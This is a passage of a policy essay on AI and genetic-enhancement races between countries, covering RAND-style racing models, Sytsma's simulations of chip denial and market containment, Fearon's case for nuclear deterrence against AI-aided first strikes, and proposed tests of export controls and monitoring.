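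The model assumes that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one, which may make racing look better than it is. If *c* doubled to 20 when both raced, each would get 50. In the case with the smaller gap, a country whose rival raced would then do better by being careful, which would get it 54. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. They also assume that both governments agree on the risks, which may be the least realistic part of the model.

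In another RAND study, Root finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. In the versions that Abraham and colleagues examine, a country always wants to race if it thinks its rival is racing, so they recommend ways for each side to check what the other is doing.

### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma tested what a follower could achieve if it waited to act. He took the simulations in which the leader eventually became a hundred times as rich as the follower, and let the follower act when the gap reached fivefold. Under one policy, which he calls full-stack denial, the follower limits the leader's access to advanced computing and slows its construction of new hardware. Under the other, ecosystem containment, the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

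The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

| Policy | Strength | Without an intelligence explosion | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| Denial | Medium | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| Denial | Strong | 92.8% | 11.5% |
| Containment | Weak | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Containment | Medium | 14.5% | 0.6% |
| Containment | Strong | 19.3% | 0.8% |

Strong denial works well without an intelligence explosion because it weakens several links in the loop. The leader learns less from using its AI and turns less of its income into hardware. In an intelligence explosion, the technology gap widens by itself, and strong denial lowers the gap's growth rate, λx, by only 0.06. If that lowered λx from 0.30 to 0.24, the gap would double every 2.9 years instead of every 2.3.

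The 93 percent is less reassuring than it looks. It comes from only about 80 runs, because nearly all the hundredfold gaps involved an intelligence explosion. Across runs with and without an explosion, strong denial succeeded about 15 percent of the time. Success also required only that the gap stay below a hundredfold, so a run that left the follower with a sixtieth of the leader's income would count as a success.

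Sytsma concludes that the timing of a policy may matter more than its strength. Suppose, for example, that a leader starts 10 percent richer than a rival and the logarithm of their income ratio grows by 20 percent a year. The leader is five times richer after about 14 years and a hundred times richer after 19. A policy that halves the growth rate from year 14 delays the hundredfold gap by about five years. A policy that cuts the growth rate by only a quarter, but begins at the start, delays it by more than six.

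In Sytsma's simulations, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involved an intelligence explosion if the follower acted early, and about half that many if it waited until the gap was fivefold. Without an explosion, timing mattered less, and strong denial worked almost as well if the follower acted a little later.

A follower that acts early can't yet tell whether it needs to. In about half of Sytsma's original simulations, the gap closed or stayed modest for 20 years without any countermeasures. In those cases, a country that tried to cripple its rival would have started a dangerous conflict over a lead that posed little threat.

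To shut rivals out, a leader would also need to control something they depend on. In 2026 the United States both leads in AI and has the most power over the supply of chips. China could restrict materials such as rare earth metals, but it can't stop American companies from buying Taiwanese chips without using or threatening force.

### From wealth to control

Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not by itself give a country the power to compel others, because that power depends on institutions, deterrence and political choices. Income per person in the United States is already about six times China's at market exchange rates, yet the American government can't dictate Chinese policy.

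If the leader had a hundred times its rival's income per person and the same population, it could spend as much on weapons as the rival's entire output by using 1 percent of its own income. It could probably defeat any country that relied on ordinary armed forces, though it would still have to design, build and learn to use the weapons.

A rival with nuclear weapons could resist much longer. The political scientist James Fearon, in the Perry World House collection, argues that such a state can protect itself without winning a battle, as long as it can destroy some of the attacker's cities. He doubts that AI would ever reliably take this ability away.

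An attacker would have to destroy or block nearly every weapon on the first attempt, without being able to rehearse the whole operation. Suppose the defender has 300 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, three would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰). Even if the chance for each weapon rose to 99.9 percent, the attacker would face a 26 percent risk that at least one survived.

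This calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently, but an AI that broke into the command system might disable all of them at once. Fearon answers that a state can disconnect the system from outside networks. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the state could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country, as criminals smuggle drugs. It could also choose its plans by flipping coins, which no AI could predict. He admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge.

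Other writers are less confident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI might make missiles and submarines much easier to find, and that even appearing to have this ability could make nuclear powers more likely to fire first. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) lists Edward Geist among those more cautious about what AI would change. Fearon draws on Geist's argument that no computer, however good, could combine enough information from sensors to guarantee a successful first strike.

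Fearon's case is strong against an invasion or a sudden attack, but it applies less to a leader that used its wealth patiently. Other countries might come to depend on the leader's AI to run their hospitals and power grids, and then have to obey for fear of losing it. But to create this dependence, the leader would have to sell them AI rather than shut them out. Those countries could protect themselves by running open-weight models on their own hardware.

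### Whether anyone could close off genetics

A leader in genetic enhancement would have much less to withhold, because most of the research is public and parents can travel to clinics abroad. China and the United States already partly restrict access to large collections of genetic data, but a rival with a large population could collect its own.

Companies can keep their newest polygenic scores secret. But a score is a sum of many small effects, so a rival that could submit enough DNA files and see the exact results could work out what each variant contributes. Distillation copies an AI model from its outputs in a similar way. Cells from iterated embryo selection would be easier to guard, because a rival would have to steal a physical sample or repeat the whole procedure.

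A genetic lead would be hard to sabotage. Rivals could attack an AI leader's few large data centres, but embryo selection can take place in hundreds of ordinary clinics, and destroying them would not take the advantage away from people who had already inherited it. However, rivals would have about twenty years to respond before the first selected children started work, whereas an AI leader might pull away within months.

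Going first also brings a smaller advantage. A five-year head start would raise the average IQ of the leader's workforce by about 0.6 points, so in the RAND model's terms, *A* is barely larger than *B*. The risks differ too. If a method harmed children, most of the harm would fall on the country that had rushed, and its rivals could learn from the mistake. A government therefore has good reason to let others go first, unless it expects gains to build up over several generations.

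None of this would threaten a nuclear-armed state directly. Smarter scientists might eventually invent something that did, but their country would have to keep the invention secret, just as it would if AI had produced it.

### Tests of exclusion

The November rule on rented computing power is a good test of chip controls. Some Chinese developers rely heavily on data centres abroad, while others mostly use chips they own in China. If the first group falls further behind American developers over the next year or two and the second does not, the rule has probably worked. If both fall behind equally, better safeguards against distillation may be the cause. Researchers would also need to track how much computing power Chinese chipmakers add each year, because even a successful rule could lose its effect once they produced enough.

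Governments could test before a crisis whether they can monitor one another's AI progress. Intelligence agencies could record what they think a foreign developer's unreleased models can do, then compare their estimates with independent tests after the models come out. If the estimates were often off by six months or more, MAIM would depend on guesses about rivals' progress.

A nuclear power could also use AI to search for its own submarines. If it repeatedly found all of them, even after the crews changed tactics, Fearon's argument would be much weaker. The argument would remain strong if just one or two submarines regularly escaped detection, since each could carry enough warheads to destroy several cities.
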